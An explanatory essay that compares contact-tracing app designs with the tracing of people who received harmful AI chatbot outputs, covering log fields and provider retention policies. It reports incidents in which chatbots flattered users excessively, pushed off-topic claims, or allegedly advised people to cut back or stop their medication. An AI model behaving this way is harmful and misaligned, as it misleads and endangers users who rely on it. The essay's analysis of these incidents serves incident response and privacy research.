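# The privacy cost of tracing who received a harmful AI output, and what contact tracing can teach

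## What contact tracing and AI log tracing each try to do

When an AI chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the company that runs it often has a stored copy of the conversation. If the same fault affected other people, the company could search its stored conversations to find and warn everyone who received the advice. The search would also cover the conversations of a great many people who received nothing harmful. Public health authorities have long faced a similar trade-off in contact tracing, because finding the people a patient may have infected means collecting the names and movements of others who turn out to be healthy. Researchers who study epidemics and those who study AI incidents rarely cite each other, so a comparison between the two kinds of tracing is mostly inference from the two literatures.

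### Tracing by interview and by phone

The World Health Organization's guideline on contact tracing (WHO, 2024) defines it as the systematic process of "identifying, assessing, managing, and supporting" the contacts of infectious people. It usually starts with an interview, in which a health worker asks someone with a diagnosis (the "case") whom they have met, where they have been and who lives with them, then lists their contacts. Who belongs on the list depends on the disease. British measles guidance counts anyone who met the case face to face, however briefly, or who spent more than 15 minutes with them in a small room. Congolese Ebola guidance also counts people who handled a patient's clothes or sheets without protection. The health worker then calls or visits each contact, tells them about the exposure and which symptoms to watch for and, for many diseases, checks on them until the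 incubation period is over.

A contact is only someone who may have caught the disease. Defining contacts broadly finds more infected people but also puts more healthy people under observation, and they can lose wages, schooling or their standing with neighbours as a result. WHO therefore wants health authorities to keep contacts' identities confidential and use them only for public health.

Tracing contacts by interview is slow. According to *Predicting Public Uptake of Digital Contact Tracing During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey study from Singapore, a tracer typically needs about 12 hours to identify 36 contacts per positive case, and people forget whom they have met. With COVID-19, a tracer who started after the diagnosis was often too late. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, studied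 40 pairs in which one person had infected the other, fitted a model of infectiousness, and estimated that between a third and a half of transmissions happened before the infecting person had symptoms. They proposed a phone app that keeps "a temporary record of proximity events" and alerts recent contacts as soon as a user tests positive. Many countries launched such apps, most using Bluetooth signals between nearby phones, and some designs kept users' names from the authorities.

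The apps could detect a meeting only if both people used one. Ferretti and colleagues had already included this weakness in a formula for the efficacy of tracing, u² × d × r, where u is the share of the population using the app, d is the probability that the app detects an infectious contact, and r is the fall in infectiousness that follows a notification. Because u is squared, an app with 60% uptake can detect at most 36% of meetings. A German survey cited in *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*, a systematic review, predicted uptake of 34.7%, which would lower that maximum to 12%.

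Where phones had the app, it could find people whom interviews would miss. Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021), in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, used data from Norway's first app, which covered 12.5% of adults. They estimated that manual tracers could not have identified at least 11% of the close contacts the app discovered. This estimate does not measure how many infections the app prevented. In July 2021, Hendricks-Sturrup and Verdi wrote in *Digital Contact Tracing Technology*, a paper for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, that evidence had not yet confirmed the promise of the apps. WHO's recommendations on how to trace contacts, with or without phones, rest on evidence that it grades as very low certainty. Contact tracing therefore offers a clear logic to borrow from, but patchy evidence of how well it works.

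### Interaction logs, harmful outputs and recipients

The AI counterpart of the contact tracer's list is the interaction log, which records what a user sent to an AI system, what it replied, and details such as the account, the time and the model version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a fuller log for AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a web browser. That log also includes the web pages the agent read, the reasoning the model wrote out before answering, location data, and identifiers for the user and the session. Companies that run consumer chatbots also keep ordinary customer records, which make it easy to link a conversation to a person. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), for example, lists names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information, IP addresses and the date and time of each request alongside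 prompts and uploaded files.

A harmful output is a reply that could injure the person who relies on it or someone else, whatever the cause. This definition is wider than the usual legal one. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the EU's AI Act both define incidents by harm that has already happened. By that standard, a reply recommending a dangerous combination of drugs is not an incident until somebody is hurt. Tracing matters most before anybody is hurt, so the definition has to cover that period.

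Two lawsuits reported in 2026 each allege that ChatGPT gave one user dangerous medical advice. *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (CBS News, July 2026) covers one. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, October 2026) covers the other, brought by the family of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly coached her to cut back her epilepsy drugs. Whether anyone else received similar advice depends a good deal on what went wrong.

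Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training or a developer's standing instructions to the model; contextual factors, such as malicious text on a web page; and what they call cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. There is most to find in the logs when a system factor is at fault, because the fault can affect everyone whose question triggers it, while a malicious web page may mislead the model in only one conversation. For example, on April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company could afterwards offer only a hypothesis about the cause. The following month, a change to the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other things.

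Companies sometimes learn of such faults from users. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes how an OpenAI model encouraged users to stop taking their medications, and how OpenAI noticed because enough of them tweeted about it. That process would have missed users who took the advice and posted nothing.

A direct recipient is the user who got the harmful output from the system itself. A downstream recipient got it through another person, an app or another AI agent. Examples are a father whose daughter reads him a chatbot's answer over the phone and a customer of a pharmacy app that runs on another company's model. WHO similarly distinguishes direct contact with an infectious person from indirect contact through a contaminated surface or the air. Downstream recipients are harder to find because no single company sees the whole path. Sidhu and colleagues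 describe the signs of an incident as scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the developers who build on a model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests combining logs from several agents to model how a malfunction might spread between them, which would put more people's records in one place.

### An example, and four reasons to trace

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and a faulty update makes it describe a dangerous combination of two drugs as safe. Engineers withdraw the update after 48 hours. In that time, users hold 200 million conversations, of which 20,000 contain the bad advice. In this invented example, only one conversation in 10,000 contains the bad advice, but thousands of people are still in danger.

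The obvious reason for the company to trace the output is to warn the people who received it. Somebody may be about to take both drugs tonight, so a warning that arrives in time is far more useful than a perfect one next month. To send it, the company needs a way to reach the person and little else. It could instead issue a public notice, as in a product recall, but that would alarm millions of people and miss anyone who didn't read it.

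Correcting what people believe is slower than warning them. A user who never took the drugs may still believe the combination is safe and tell a sister so six months later. A good correction has to address what the chatbot told that user, and since chatbots word their answers differently each time, a person or program has to go back to the particular reply. A correction therefore requires more of the conversation than a warning does, and it stays useful for longer.

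Compensation requires the most information. A claimant has to show that they received the output, relied on it and came to harm, so the evidence must identify them by name and be kept until a court or an insurer has finished with it. The claim also involves medical facts that the log may never have contained.

Log tracing can also be used to count harmful conversations. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) works through a real case, estimating in how many conversations per year AI systems encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who come to them for support. Counting doesn't require anyone to identify the users or go through every conversation. In the drug example, a random sample of one million conversations, half a percent of the total, would contain about 100 with the bad advice. Multiplying by 200 gives the right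 order of magnitude, 20,000, with a standard error of about 2,000. The provider could strip the account details from the sample before anyone looked at it. The same sample would be nearly useless for warning people, since it would find about 100 recipients and miss the other 19,900 or so.

Only counting can be done without identities. Warning someone doesn't require their name, but it does require linking the conversation to an account, an address or a device to deliver the message. Twenty thousand conversations may come from fewer than 20,000 people, because some will have asked twice, and counting the people requires at least a random code for each account to spot the repeats. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm from one model, spread over many people, should count as one incident or many. A regulator that decides to count people will need slightly more revealing data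 than one that counts conversations.

Most of what companies have publicly done after harmful outputs fits none of the four. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) catalogues responses to reported incidents, including the death of a 16-year-old to whom ChatGPT had allegedly given details of suicide methods. OpenAI said afterwards that it was working on easier access to emergency services, ways to connect users with trusted contacts, and stronger protections for teenagers. These measures improve later conversations but don't help people who have already received a similar answer.

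### Privacy cost

The privacy cost of tracing is what it lets anyone learn about people, including people who were never exposed. It depends on whose data the tracing involves, what the data reve ​al, and who learns it.

The two kinds of tracing differ greatly on the first question. A manual tracer starts from one patient and works outwards to a few dozen others. In the drug example, the provider does not know where to start, so a full search covers 200 million conversations, 199,980,000 of which do not contain the advice. Nobody learns anything from a conversation if a program scans it, finds nothing and keeps no record of the scan. But if an employee reads doubtful matches to check them, the employee learns what those users asked. A true match can also reveal more than the exposure, since people who ask about two particular drugs probably take at least one of them, or live with someone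 who does.

The third question is easy to overlook because "private" sounds like something a system either is or isn't. Hendricks-Sturrup and Verdi reproduce a comparison of tracing tools that considers privacy from snoopers, from other contacts and from the authorities separately. Software that health workers use to manage their lists hides a contact's exposure from other contacts but not from the tracers. Some wearable badges offer more privacy from the authorities because only local researchers have access, but they remain open to snoopers who link the badge data with other information. An AI provider could likewise keep a recipient's name from every outsider and still give its own staff a new list of people who asked about a dangerous drug combination. A careless notification could also reveal that the recipient had asked about it to anyone who shares their tablet.

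Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report from a workshop of 30 experts, describe a paradox in which logs that make an AI system accountable may themselves amount to surveillance. For example, a medical agent could make a catastrophic error, so someone must be able to audit it, but the audit trail may hold intimate details about patients. They do not think engineering alone can resolve this, because somebody has to decide how much exposure to accept in exchange for accountability.

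### A record made for tracing, and a record already there

Contact-tracing apps and AI logs differ in where the record comes from. Before 2020 no health authority had a list of whose phone had been near whose. The apps had to create one, which left their designers unusually free to decide what the record would contain, how long it would last and whether it would ever leave the phone. Where the app was voluntary, people could also opt out by not installing it, and many did.

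An AI service often already holds its record for reasons unrelated to tracing. Ordinary ChatGPT chats stay in the account until the user deletes them. The purposes listed in OpenAI's policy include answering users, improving and personalising the service, showing advertisements to users on its cheaper plans, preventing fraud, communicating with users and preventing harm to them. A warning about bad drug advice would arguably fit the last two. Searching everyone else's conversations to send that warning is a larger step, and few people will have had it in mind when they typed a question into a chatbot.

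A contact tracing app records a meeting only if both people use it, so the share of meetings it records is roughly the square of the participation rate. An AI provider's existing record avoids this problem because the service is a party to every conversation. If the provider in the example still has 90% of the conversations from the 48 hours, and the missing ones are typical, a perfect search finds about 18,000 of the 20,000. An app would need 95% of the population to participate to record the same share of meetings. But nobody designed the provider's record to limit what it reveals. It contains people's own words, whereas a well-designed app stored random codes.

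The difference is one of degree, since some AI services keep very little. Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them, so there is nothing to search. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs by default for an initial period, and for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions. A provider that followed this advice would, like the app designers in 2020, create a record about everyone because some of them might later need to be found.

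## How contact-tracing apps warned people without naming them

The designers of contact-tracing apps in early 2020 agreed on most of the engineering. Each phone would send out a random code by Bluetooth, change it every few minutes so that nobody could track the phone, and store the codes it received from nearby phones. None of that requires a name or a location. The designers disagreed about what should happen after someone tested positive. The patient's records then have to be compared with other people's, and whoever runs the comparison may learn who met whom.

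Exposure notification means warning people that they may have been exposed, without necessarily telling any authority who they are. It can use centralised matching, in which a server compares the records and its operator learns who was exposed. It can also use decentralised matching, in which the server publishes a list and each person's phone checks it, without the operator learning who was exposed.

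### A server that finds the contacts

Singapore launched TraceTogether, the first national Bluetooth tracing app, on 20 March 2020. *BlueTrace* (Bay, Kek and colleagues, 2020), written by engineers at the government's technology agency and released the following month, describes the app's protocol. A user registers with a phone number, and the server stores a random user code with it. The server makes temporary identifiers by encrypting the user code together with a start and an expiry time. Only the health authority holds the key that decrypts them. Each identifier lasts 15 minutes, and phones download a batch in advance so they can work without an internet connection.

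When two phones meet, they exchange identifiers, their models and the signal strength. The app needs the models because some popular phones transmit a thousand times more powerfully than others, so the same signal strength can correspond to very different distances. Each phone keeps its list of encounters for 21 days. If the user tests positive, the health authority asks for the list and supplies a code that authorises the upload. The authority then decrypts the identifiers, picks out the encounters that were long and close enough, and looks up the phone numbers. A human tracer calls the contacts.

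Bay and colleagues advised against automatic warnings. Software that measures duration and distance will miss a short meeting in an unventilated room, which a tracer would often treat as close contact. A tracer can also decide to trace the contacts of a contact before the first test result is back, and can explain frightening news to the person who receives it.

The drawback is that the authority can identify everyone involved. Cho, Ippolito and Yu (2020) point out in *Contact Tracing Mobile Apps for COVID-19* that once a patient uploads the list, the government can find the phone number of every user the patient met. Because it can link any identifier to a number, it could also put Bluetooth receivers in public places and follow users who never tested positive. Cho and colleagues saw no reason to think that it did so. They also note that refusing to help the health ministry map one's movements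 is a crime in Singapore, so a patient's consent to the upload was not fully free.

ROBERT, a protocol from the French computing institute Inria and the German security institute Fraunhofer AISEC, also uses a central server but does not use phone numbers. France used it in its StopCovid app from June 2020. *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems* (Morio, Esiyok and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 12.3 million downloads of the app. On registration, the server gives each phone a permanent code and a supply of temporary identifiers. A patient uploads the identifiers of the phones that were nearby, and the server decrypts them to find the permanent codes and updates a risk score for each one. Each phone queries the server several times a day and receives a yes or no on whether its user is at risk.

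Inria's *Protocole ROBERT* (2020), an illustrated guide for the public, assures readers that the central database has no access to a user's name, phone number or location. It also says the database does not record who tested positive, because patients upload other people's identifiers and not their own. But a record kept under a permanent code is still pseudonymous, meaning that the rest of the data may identify the person even without a name. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) argues that the server's operator could combine many patients' uploads into a map of who met whom and when, then put names to it by comparing it with another social network. ROBERT's designers proposed preventing this by sending the identifiers each patient uploads through an anonymous network. Troncoso and colleagues, who were promoting a rival system, replied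 that the operator could still reconstruct the map.

### A phone that checks for itself

Researchers at universities across Europe designed the rival system, DP-3T. They assumed that the server's operator could not be trusted to protect anybody's privacy, so they looked for data the server could do without. Their main change was to have patients upload their own codes instead of the codes of the people they had met. A patient's own codes are random numbers that contain no information about anyone else.

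Google and Apple announced a very similar system in April 2020 and built it into their phones' operating systems, leaving each country to write its own app that used it. Suppose two strangers, Anna and Marek, sit together on a train for half an hour, and Anna tests positive four days later.

Anna's phone has been drawing a new random key every day. According to Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020), the key is 16 bytes long and the phone keeps the last 14 of them. The phone divides the day into 144 intervals of ten minutes and computes an identifier by encrypting the number of the current interval with a key derived from the day's key:

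identifier = AES(derived key, interval number)

Anyone with Anna's key for that day can compute all the identifiers her phone used. Without the key, an observer cannot feasibly tell whether two identifiers come from the same phone.

Her phone broadcasts its current identifier about four times a second. Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020) has the phone change identifiers at random intervals of 10 to 20 minutes. The phone changes its Bluetooth address at the same time, because keeping the old address would link the new identifier to the previous one. Each broadcast also carries a little encrypted metadata, including the phone's transmission power. Marek's phone scans for broadcasts at least every five minutes and stores what it receives, along with the time and signal strength. These records stay on his phone.

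After Anna tests positive, a health authority has to authorise her upload, because otherwise anyone could raise a false alarm. In Germany's Corona-Warn-App, she would have scanned a QR code at the test centre, and her phone would have fetched the result and requested a number that permits one upload. If she consents, the phone sends the server its keys for the days when she could have infected people, up to a maximum of 14 days. If a person never tests positive, their keys stay on their phone.

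The server adds Anna's keys to a public list, and every phone using the system downloads it. Marek's phone recomputes the 144 identifiers for each key, compares them with those it has stored, and finds matches from the train. An identifier matches only if his phone received it within two hours of when Anna's phone should have sent it.

A match shows only that the two phones were in radio range, possibly on opposite sides of a window, so the phone estimates the risk. It uses the published key to unlock the metadata, which includes the power at which Anna's phone sent the signal. Subtracting the strength of the received signal gives the loss, a rough guide to distance. The phone combines the loss with the length of the contact and compares the resulting score with a threshold set by the health authority. The Swiss app adds up all the matches from one day. For instance, if an authority counted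 close minutes in full and more distant minutes at half, ten close minutes and twenty distant ones would score 20 and pass a threshold of 15. The estimate was crude at first. According to DP-3T's public repository, the calibration between phone models was incomplete, and the team set its thresholds conservatively to reduce false alarms, which presumably meant missing some real exposures.

Marek's phone then shows him a warning and advice on what to do. The health authority finds out about him only if he contacts it.

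### What each party can learn

The comparison below draws on the specifications and on the analyses by Troncoso and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues. It assumes that each party examines any data it receives but does not break into anyone else's equipment.

| Design | Server's operator | Health authority | Other users | Eavesdropper with a Bluetooth receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueTrace | Every user's phone number; after an upload, whom the patient met, when and for how long | The same, since it controls the server, plus who the patient is | That they were exposed; the tracer does not name the patient | Changing identifiers and phone models |
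| ROBERT | A permanent code for each phone; after an upload, which codes were near a patient | Who tested positive; exposed people only if they get in touch | That they were exposed in the past two weeks | Changing identifiers |
| DP-3T, simplest version | Patients' keys and, at upload, their network addresses; nothing about contacts | Who tested positive; exposed people only if they get in touch | That they were exposed; with their own recording equipment, also exactly when | Changing identifiers; for patients, which ones belong together over the whole contagious period |
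| Google/Apple | As for DP-3T | As for DP-3T | As for DP-3T | As for DP-3T, but only within a single day |

In the decentralised designs only patients upload keys, so someone who watches internet traffic, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can learn of a diagnosis from the upload even if its contents are unreadable. Troncoso and colleagues propose that every phone send fake uploads from time to time, so that a real one doesn't stand out. They also advise the server's operator not to log network addresses, and Google's specification forbids keeping such metadata once the keys are on the list.

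### How the decentralised design leaks

Even a warning that names no one can identify a patient. Cho and colleagues observe that a user who had been near only one person in the past two weeks would know from the warning who was infected. No design can prevent this, because the information is in the warning itself.

When a user has had more contacts, decentralised matching makes it easier to infer which of them was infected. The list of keys is public, so a curious user who records exactly when each identifier arrived can look up when the infected person was nearby and try to remember who was there. With centralised matching, the same user would have to register many accounts, use each for a short time and see which one received the warning. ROBERT's designers counted this as an advantage. *Sybil attack*, an issue posted on the public code repository for the French app's server, questioned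 that advantage because the code seemed to have nothing to stop one person from registering dozens of accounts.

Troncoso and colleagues argue that few patients are at risk from a curious user. They say friends and family will hear about the diagnosis anyway, and strangers are hard to identify without something like surveillance cameras and face recognition. That leaves people who share a routine, such as passengers on the same bus or a supermarket cashier, and identifying a patient among them would probably break data protection law. The argument is weakest for friends and family, since some patients would rather not tell them. One version of DP-3T lets patients leave chosen hours out of the upload, partly to protect people in close-knit communities.

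*Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020), a review of the early protocols, concludes that DP-3T protects contacts better than it protects infected people. It also reports the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay's argument that decentralisation opens new ways to attack privacy. Both points seem right, but the attacks differ in scale. A curious user can identify only people who have been nearby, whereas the operator of a central server can study the contacts of every patient who uploads a list.

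Linking a patient's identifiers is a related leak. In the simplest version of DP-3T, the phone makes each day's secret seed by applying a hash function (a calculation that is easy to do and infeasible to reverse) to the seed of the day before:

SK(today) = H(SK(yesterday))

A patient then uploads only the seed for the first contagious day, and every phone can calculate the patient's identifiers from that day on. This saves a lot of data but reveals that all the identifiers belong to one person. With a new identifier every 15 minutes, five contagious days produce 480. An observer who was near the patient at 10:11 and again at 14:14 can look for someone who was there both times, and anyone with receivers around a town could retrace part of the patient's route.

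The designers responded with two more versions. One draws a separate seed for every 15 minutes and publishes the identifiers only in scrambled form, so that other users can't tell which ones belong to the same patient. It needs 2,880 bytes per patient, compared with 36 for the simplest version. With 6,294 new cases a day, Germany's peak as of May 2020, every phone would have had to download 17.29 MB a day instead of 0.19 MB. The other version uses a new seed every two to four hours and would have needed 2.88 MB a day with four-hour seeds. Google and Apple's daily keys expose more than either version, since all of a patient's identifiers from one day can be linked, though not those from different days. In its repository, the DP-3T project urges the two companies to adopt its later privacy improvements.

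Troncoso and colleagues also proposed a defence against receivers that pick up identifiers from a distance. The phone would split each identifier into pieces, and a receiver would need several of them to reconstruct it. On their assumptions, a phone within 5 metres would reconstruct the identifier in five minutes more than 99.9% of the time, and an ordinary receiver 16 metres away would do so less than 1% of the time. But the scheme would probably have required changes to phones' Bluetooth chips, which nobody could make during a pandemic.

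Another way to limit these leaks is to run the protocol inside the operating system, where neither apps nor users can read the stored identifiers. Google and Apple did this, but in April 2021 AppCensus, a company that studies app privacy, reported a flaw in the Android version. The cryptography worked as designed, but phones were copying the identifiers they sent and received into the system log, a diagnostic record that some preinstalled apps could read. By comparing the log with the public list of keys, such an app could in principle have found out that the phone's owner had tested positive or had been near someone who had. Google replied that it was already rolling out a fix and had no indication that anyone had used the data.

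### Replayed signals and false alarms

An attacker can also record an identifier in one place, such as outside a test centre, and rebroadcast it in a crowded station. If the identifier's owner tests positive, people who were never near them will get a warning. These false warnings can send people into quarantine needlessly and lead others to ignore the app, though they don't reveal anything about anyone.

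The designers' main defence against rebroadcasting was to make identifiers expire. In the simplest version of DP-3T, an attacker has to rebroadcast an identifier on the same day, and in the version with separate seeds, within the same 15 minutes. Google and Apple's two-hour tolerance is in between. No time limit stops an attacker who relays the signal immediately. BlueTrace's identifiers also expire after 15 minutes, but Bay and colleagues ultimately rely on the human tracer, who can ask whether the supposed contact was ever in that station.

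ROBERT's designers had defended their server as a protection against false alarms. The abstract of *ROBERT* says that fully decentralised systems "face important challenges" in security and robustness against malicious users. Morio and colleagues tested this by building formal models of ROBERT, DP-3T and the German app in Tamarin, a program that searches a protocol for attacks. Whenever Tamarin found an attack, they wrote down the general pattern, excluded it and searched again, until the program could prove that no others existed within the model. They found 27 patterns across the three systems, with ROBERT the most vulnerable to mass false alarms.

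A ROBERT patient uploads other people's identifiers, so one dishonest patient can add any that an antenna or a friend's phone has picked up. Morio and colleagues imagine a group of pranksters in which one member gets a positive test. Under ROBERT, the group can alarm everyone any member has met. In the German app, they can pass the authorisation to upload to whichever member has met the most people and alarm that member's contacts. Under DP-3T's strictest rules, which commit a phone to its keys before the test, they can alarm only the contacts of the member who tested positive.

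One of the researchers, Dennis Jackson, had helped design DP-3T, but the models are public and anyone can rerun the proofs. The result weakens the security case for ROBERT but doesn't affect Bay and colleagues' case for human judgement.

### Why coverage grows with the square of uptake

Ferretti and colleagues' formula squares uptake because both people need the app, whether it is centralised or decentralised. If 60% of a population has the app and people meet without regard to who has it, the chance that both do is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In 100 such meetings, both people have the app in 36, only one has it in 48, and neither has it in 16. The app misses all 48 meetings in which only one person has it.

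If uptake fell from 60% to 30%, the share of meetings covered would drop from 36% to 9%. Norway's first app, which 12.5% of adults used, could have covered less than 2% of meetings between adults.

The rule assumes that people mix at random, which they don't. Suppose that half the population has 90% uptake, the other half has 30%, and each half meets only its own members. Average uptake is still 60%, but coverage is the average of 81% and 9%, which is 45%. Coverage can therefore be higher than the rule predicts in a workplace or a city where most people use the app, and much lower elsewhere. Other losses depend only on the patient, so they reduce coverage once instead of twice. If 70% of users who tested positive uploaded their keys, coverage in the random case would drop from 36% to about 25%.

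Troncoso and colleagues wrote that the system would not be greatly impaired if a small, cautious group stayed away because of the privacy attacks. But if one user in ten leaves, coverage falls by 19%, because both people in a meeting need the app and 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. They and ROBERT's designers also argued that people would not adopt an app that failed to protect their privacy. Neither team offers evidence for this, but if it is true, distrust makes the app less useful even to people who accept it, because it can't record their meetings with people who refuse it.

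### The safeguards

Both teams promised "privacy-preserving" tracing. In practice, keeping that promise depended on seven safeguards, and the decentralised designs had more of them than the centralised ones.

- Voluntary use. In the Google/Apple system, people choose whether to take part, and patients choose again whether to upload their keys.
- Random identifiers. The codes change about every 15 minutes and mean nothing to a passer-by. In the centralised designs they still mean something to the server's operator, who can decrypt them.
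- Local matching. The phone compares the records, so there is no central list of exposed people for anyone to steal or demand. BlueTrace and ROBERT do not have this safeguard.
- Short retention. DP-3T deletes data from phones and the server after 14 days, and BlueTrace deletes encounters from phones after 21. The retention period can be this short because an old contact no longer matters to the epidemic.
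- Limited purpose. Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* promises that only public health authorities will use the system, and only for COVID-19. DP-3T's designers tried to make such promises less necessary by collecting too little for any other use, and in May 2020 they dropped the sharing of data for research from their design. Singapore's authorities held data that could serve other purposes, and the police later gained access to it.
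- Planned shutdown. Troncoso and colleagues expected DP-3T to dismantle itself, since patients would stop uploading keys when the epidemic ended and the last data would expire two weeks later. Most European countries suspended their apps in the first half of 2022.
- Published code. DP-3T put its designs and software online and revised them in response to public comments. Morio and colleagues could fill gaps in ROBERT's specification by reading the French server's code, although they had no way to confirm that the server was actually running it. Google and Apple published specifications, but DP-3T's members still had to ask the two companies to let outsiders audit the code that carried them out.

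## What an AI service has to keep before anyone is harmed

A contact-tracing phone can store very little because its designers knew from the start that an exposure meant being close to another phone for long enough. An AI provider has to decide what to keep before it knows which of its replies will turn out to be harmful, and it can't later recover anything it didn't keep.

### The fields that find a recipient

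In the example of the faulty update that called a dangerous drug combination safe, the provider needs four things from each conversation to warn the recipients. The text of the reply shows whether it contained the bad advice. The time narrows the search to the 48 hours in question. The model version matters because companies often give an update to some users before others, so two people who asked in the same minute may have received answers from different versions. Finally, the provider needs an account or contact address to send the warning to.

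An AI service has to store its replies, because investigators can't reliably recreate them by asking the model the same question again. Microsoft, in guidance for teams that respond to AI incidents, notes that investigators of ordinary software can replay a failure because the same input produces the same bad output. A model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, so without the stored reply nobody can be sure what the user read.

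An AI service can often trace who received a harmful output without keeping the user's name, payment details, uploaded files or most of the conversation. The question just before the reply is harder to leave out, because "yes, that's fine" is dangerous only as an answer to particular questions. Occasionally an earlier message matters too. A dose that is safe for most adults may be unsafe for someone who mentioned ten messages earlier that she was pregnant.

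Some faults don't show in the text. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice when a limit on requests blocks the lookup. Each generic answer looks normal by itself. If the service kept a record of each failed lookup, it could find all of these answers without anyone reading them.

Other useful records describe the software rather than its users. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was running, which prompt templates and settings were active, and which customers had access to the new version. Apart from the last item, this is a history of the software, and the bank could keep it for decades with almost no loss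 of privacy. Each conversation then needs only a time and a version number to link it to that history.

Finding the cause of a fault requires different records from finding who received the faulty output. An engineer looking for the cause wants everything about a conversation, including the model's written reasoning, but may need only a few dozen conversations, which users who complain can volunteer. To find the recipients, the provider needs only a few fields, but from every user.

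### What the main providers keep

The retention periods below apply in late 2026. They come from the companies' own pages, chiefly OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*; Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*; and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and *Abuse monitoring*. An API is the interface other companies use to build a model into their own products. The last column assumes that a provider discovers on day 45 that a reply it gave on day 0 was dangerous.

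| Service | What the provider keeps | Conversation on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: saved ChatGPT chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Available unless deleted |
| OpenAI: temporary ChatGPT chats | Up to 30 days | Gone |
| Anthropic: consumer Claude chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Available unless deleted |
| Google: Gemini chats with "Keep Activity" on | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Available unless deleted |
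| Google: temporary Gemini chats, or "Keep Activity" off | 72 hours | Gone |
| OpenAI: API | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs | Gone, unless the customer used a feature that stores conversations |
| Anthropic: API | Up to 30 days | Gone |
| Google: Gemini API | 55 days | Available for ten more days |
| OpenAI: zero data retention | No prompts or replies | Never stored |
| Anthropic: zero data retention | Results of safety classifiers | Never stored |
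| Google: zero data retention | A log entry stripped of content and identifiers | Never stored |

All three companies make exceptions, for example when the law requires them to keep data. OpenAI has had to keep data under a court order.

A provider's records are therefore most complete for ordinary consumer chats, and the gaps elsewhere matter for tracing. People probably choose a temporary chat, or delete a saved one, more often when the subject is embarrassing or illegal. If so, a search would miss a disproportionate number of people who had asked about drugs or self-harm. When an app uses the provider's API, the account belongs to the company that built the app, so a provider that finds the bad advice in its log may have no contact details for the person who read it.

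Several longer retention periods exist, usually to catch people who misuse the service. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage rules, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. Asking whether two medicines are safe together breaks no rule, so a wrong answer would probably not trigger a flag. A user who presses the "thumbs down" button is more likely to leave a lasting record, because Anthropic keeps feedback and the associated data for five years.

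Other long-lived copies are no longer linked to the user. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, disconnected from the account. If a user lets Anthropic train models on their chats, it may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. A provider could use these copies to count harmful replies, but not to warn the people who received them.

Even where a complete record exists, the provider may have promised not to use it for tracing. Google logs the prompts and replies of paying API customers "solely for detecting violations" of its rules on prohibited use. Searching those logs for people who received bad medical advice is arguably a different purpose, even if the aim is to help them.

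### Zero data retention and the customer's own copy

"Zero" data retention usually has exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. When a Gemini API customer lets the model use Google Search, Google stores those prompts and replies for 30 days, and the customer can't turn this off. But providers keep no copy of most text from zero-retention customers, so in the drug example the provider couldn't even estimate how many of those customers' users received the advice.

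In 2026 the biggest AI companies began to question whether they could offer this arrangement for their strongest models. Since 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' retention for the models the company considers most capable of serious misuse, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works, and a system that deletes each request after checking it couldn't connect the failures. By default no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they can't alter records each access.

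OpenAI took a different approach with Private Safety Processing, a system it announced on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies that day. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), zero-retention customers keep the content on infrastructure they control, automated systems look for patterns across it, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic then announced a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which keeps monitoring records in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer's staff. Until it is ready, some eligible customers can use zero data retention with the general-release versions of the newest models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

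Under both systems the provider keeps no readable copy, but a copy exists. Neither company designed its system to trace harmful replies, but a hospital that holds a month of its own AI records could search them if the provider told it what to look for. The provider would never need to see the records. The hospital is also more likely than the provider to know who its patients are. This would work only if every customer were willing and able to run the search, and the provider knew which customers to ask.

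### Privacy defaults and slow investigations

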